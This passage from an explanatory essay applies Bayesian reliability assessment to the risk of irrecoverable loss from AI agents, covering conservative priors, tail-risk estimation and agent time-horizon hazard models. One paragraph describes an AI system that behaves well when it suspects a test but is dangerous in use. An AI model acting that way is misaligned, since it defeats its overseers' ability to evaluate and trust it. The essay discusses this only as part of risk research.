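Suppose that every value of p between 0 and 1 seemed equally plausible. The chance of n loss-free steps is then the average of (1 − p)^n over all these values:

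∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1).

In the same way, the chance of n + m loss-free steps is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by the first result gives the chance of m more loss-free steps after n of them:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After a million loss-free steps, the chance of getting through another million without a loss is about 50%, and through another ten million about 9%. To be 99% sure of getting through the next million, the company would need a record of 99 million loss-free steps. The chance of avoiding a loss approaches zero as the number of future steps grows.

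This happens even though the system looks safer after every step. The chance of loss at the next step, 1/(n + 2), shrinks as the record gets longer. But these chances add up to infinity, like the limits ε/t in a schedule, so eventual loss is certain.

The reason is that the uniform prior gives no weight to the possibility that p is exactly zero. Every prior that leaves out zero has the same result. Littlewood and Strigini use a more flexible family of priors for systems that run continuously. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

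((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a,

where a and b describe the assessor's prior beliefs. The number b has the same effect as b extra hours of failure-free testing. If a is 1 and the assessor tests for 1,000 hours but wants a 50% chance of surviving a million more, b has to be 999,000. Nearly all of the confidence then comes from beliefs that the assessor held before the test. Over an unlimited period, the chance of survival is still zero.

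### When loss may be impossible

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, use P for the probability that a program has no fault that could cause a dangerous failure. A program without such a fault never fails dangerously, so the probability of no dangerous failure over any period, however long, is at least P.

The assessor still has to spread the remaining probability, 1 − P, over the positive values of p, and few people could justify a particular choice. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by using whichever choice gives the lowest chance of future survival. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst case puts all of the remaining probability on a single value q. After n loss-free steps, the chance of m more is then

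[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n],

and the assessor uses the q that makes this as small as possible. If q were close to 1, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed already. If q were close to 0, it would hardly ever fail in the future either. The worst value is somewhere in between, and it gets smaller as m grows.

The table gives the chance of further survival after a long loss-free record. The last two columns use the conservative method.

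| Further steps, compared with the record so far | Uniform prior | P = 0.5 | P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same number | 50% | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| 10 times as many | 9.1% | 59.6% | 92.7% |
| 100 times as many | 1.0% | 51.6% | 90.5% |
| no end date | 0% | 50% | 90% |

Testing helps a great deal over a limited period, but in the worst case it doesn't help at all if there is no end date. This is because q may be positive but too small for any feasible test to detect, like the tiny leak that stops a set from being absorbing. To keep the lifetime loss probability to 1%, the company would then have to be 99% sure, before any testing, that loss was impossible.

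A less cautious assessor might set P at 0.5 and spread the other half of the probability evenly over all values of p. After 1,000 recovery attempts without a loss, the estimated chance of surviving forever would rise from 50% to 99.9%. Under this prior, a faulty procedure probably fails often, so 1,000 successes nearly rule out a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that this prior looks pessimistic before the test but leads to overconfidence afterwards.

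Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, let the assessor give separate probabilities for several ranges of p. Suppose the company is 90% sure that its restoration procedure cannot fail, and gives a 9% chance to a failure probability above zero but no higher than one in a million, and a 1% chance to anything higher. A long enough record can rule out the highest range, but it can't distinguish a tiny risk from none, so by their formula the worst-case chance of surviving forever never rises above 0.90/0.99, or 90.9%.

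A single failure ends the argument, because the company then knows that failure is possible. Repairing the fault doesn't restore the earlier confidence, since the repair may not have worked. Following a cautious rule from earlier research, Salako and Muhammad keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. In one of their examples, an assessor wants to be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 in total if one fails. With a conservative prior that agrees with the uniform one on the probabilities of three ranges, the figures are 46,861 and 52,320.

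### Where could the prior confidence come from?

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest using proofs, inspections and the developer's record with similar products. But an old product that never failed may still have had faults, so they also consider "quasi-fault-free" software, whose failure probability is very close to zero. Such software is nearly as good as fault-free software over a limited lifetime, but it gives no protection over an unlimited one.

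Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have substantial prior confidence that a self-driving car on public roads has zero probability of an accident. Such cars rely on machine learning, and the established methods of checking conventional software work less well on it. The researchers think the argument better suits simple vehicles in controlled surroundings, such as driverless metro trains. The server agent is more like the car on a public road. The company might still be able to justify a high P for one simple part of the system, such as a backup store that the agent cannot write to. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions in separate, simple parts.

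Even moderate prior confidence can support a gradual start. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an operator with P = 0.92 and no accidents so far can be 95% confident of avoiding accidents during further operation totalling five times the amount so far. If the fleet grows at a constant rate, that much operation takes only about 1.45 times as long as the period so far. The operator can extend the period repeatedly as the accident-free record grows. The lifetime risk still can't exceed 1 − P, or 8%, so each extension doesn't add another 5% risk as a new annual risk budget would. But if the operator's 92% was too optimistic, the 8% limit is too low.

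### Independent draws or one unknown fact?

People who discuss AI risk disagree about whether failures accumulate. Suppose someone estimates a 5% chance that a new AI system causes a catastrophe in its first month. If every month carries an independent 5% risk, the chance of a catastrophe within five years is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

But the 5% may be the chance that training gave the system the wrong values. In the simplest version of this view, a system causes a catastrophe in the first month if it has the wrong values, and never does otherwise. As with the hidden coin, the risk after five years is then still 5%, and running more copies doesn't increase it.

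But a fixed flaw can also produce independent failures. Suppose a system never changes, and 1% of the possible questions trigger a dangerous answer. If each question users ask is a random draw, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63% after 100 questions. Bishop and colleagues describe conventional software in much the same way. The input may completely determine whether a program fails, but nobody knows which inputs will arrive or which of them cause failures.

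An intermediate view, familiar to engineers who run computer systems, is that most of the risk comes just after launch. This makes early testing valuable, but a small constant risk that remains afterwards will still add up.

An assessor who can't decide between these views should average the lifetime risks they imply. If the 5% is equally likely to be a one-off risk or a new risk every month, the lifetime risk is half of 5% plus half of 100%, or 52.5%. The assumption of independence also matters for shorter periods. Salako and Muhammad report earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly affected conservative estimates.

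A clean record also loses much of its value when the system or its job changes. If the company installs a new model in its server agent every six months, the old model's record is evidence about the new one only as far as the two are similar. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no accepted measure of similarity between software products.

### Risks too rare to sample

If a dangerous failure is too rare to appear in tests, researchers may be able to estimate its probability from the AI model's structure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes this approach using a hypothetical "catastrophe detector" that examines an AI system's output and reports whether it would cause large-scale harm. The goal is to estimate the probability that the detector reports harm on inputs drawn from a given distribution, even though billions of samples may not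 contain a single case.

In their example, the detector reports a catastrophe only if an output is extreme in 20 particular ways at once. Suppose researchers find a separate feature inside the model responsible for each of these, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small for any test to reveal.

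The calculation depends entirely on independence. If the same unusual input activates all 20 features, the probability could be as high as 1%.

The Alignment Research Center also proposes a more systematic method. A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns a list of numbers into another list. The researchers start with a simple description of the likely inputs, such as a multivariate normal distribution. They calculate the means and covariances of the numbers after the first layer, and approximate the distribution of those numbers by a normal distribution with the same means and covariances. They repeat this for every layer, including those of the detector, and estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the final distribution. The errors in this approximation may be largest for the rare cases that matter most.

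In their experiments, such methods had not done better than importance sampling. This older technique tests dangerous-looking inputs far more often than they occur in practice, then gives each one less weight to correct for it. Suppose a certain type of command makes up one in a million of the server agent's actions. If testers tried commands of that type 1,000 times and destroyed the system 10 times, they would estimate that this type adds a risk of 10⁻⁸ per action. But the method works only if the testers know which types of input might be dangerous.

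Tail-risk estimates could be especially useful for an AI system that behaves well when it suspects a test, because such a system could pass every test and still be dangerous in use. The Alignment Research Center argues that the system would probably misjudge whether it was being tested on a few inputs, so its estimated risk would be much higher than a harmless system's. Even an inaccurate estimate would then be useful. However, the researchers do not yet know how to build the detector that the method requires.

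### How AI agents' failures add up

The largest body of data on failures over long runs concerns whether AI agents finish their tasks. These data can show how errors accumulate, but they can't provide a value for the probability of irrecoverable loss, because that loss doesn't depend only on whether the task succeeds. An agent that fails to install an update can often try again, and an agent that installs it may have deleted the only backup along the way.

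METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task that the agent completes half the time. The length of a task is the time that it takes a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, its probability of completing a task of length t is

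2^(−t/T),

where T is the 50% horizon. Such an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and its 80% horizon is about 0.32 · T.

Measured 80% horizons are shorter than the constant-hazard model predicts. The model implies that they should be about a third as long as the 50% horizons, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found them to be between a sixth and a quarter as long. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Its 50% horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 289 minutes, which gives an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes under the constant-hazard model, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. For tasks of that length, the constant-hazard model predicts a failure rate of about 6%, whereas METR's figure implies 20%.

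Later analyses used a Weibull curve, which allows the chance of failure to change during a task:

exp(−(t/s)^κ).

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Hamilton that found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for humans. It also quotes Ord's revised view from 2026 that the hazard of AI agents probably falls during a task rather than staying constant. The two horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 correspond to a κ of about 0.48.

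A falling hazard makes success on long tasks much more likely. With κ = 0.48, an agent would complete about 12% of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 0.1% under a constant hazard. But (t/s)^κ grows without limit, so the chance of success approaches zero as tasks get longer.

However, the hazard may not fall within any one task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 50 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. The agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the longest runs are mainly on easy tasks. The average hazard falls, although it is constant within every task. The example of the two restoration procedures worked the same way. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, time-horizon curves can't distinguish a hazard that falls within each task from a mix of easy and hard tasks, but repeated runs of the same task can.

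The hazard can also rise within a run. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a plan and the information needed to follow it, so they only had to carry out the steps. The models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes, although models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this.

Voting can greatly reduce the error rate. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a system of language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system sampled answers for each move separately until one was a set number of votes ahead. The final sequence of moves had no errors.

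The lead in votes behaves like a gambler's fortune. Suppose each vote is independent and correct with probability 0.99, and all wrong votes agree with each other. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the probability of choosing the wrong one is

1/(1 + 99^k).

For k = 3, the probability of an error at each step is about one in a million, so a million steps would contain about one error on average. For k = 4, it is about one in 100 million, which gives a 1% chance of any error in a million steps. But if the models share a misconception and usually give the same wrong answer at some step, more votes make that error more likely.

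One run of about a million error-free steps is also too little evidence for such a small probability. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the per-step error probability is about three in a million, roughly 300 times the 10⁻⁸ needed to keep the risk over another million steps to 1%.

To learn about irrecoverable loss, a company would have to test recovery itself. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies conservative Bayesian inference to the probability that a robot in an unsafe state goes on to fail catastrophically, which corresponds to the step from Fault to Lost in the server example. The company could deliberately cause faults on copies of its servers and have the agent restore them. About 3,000 successful restorations in a row would support a failure probability below 0.001 with 95% confidence. The schedule with a 1%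 lifetime limit allows only about 6 × 10⁻⁹ at the 1,000th attempt, and supporting that figure would take nearly 500 million successful restorations in a row.
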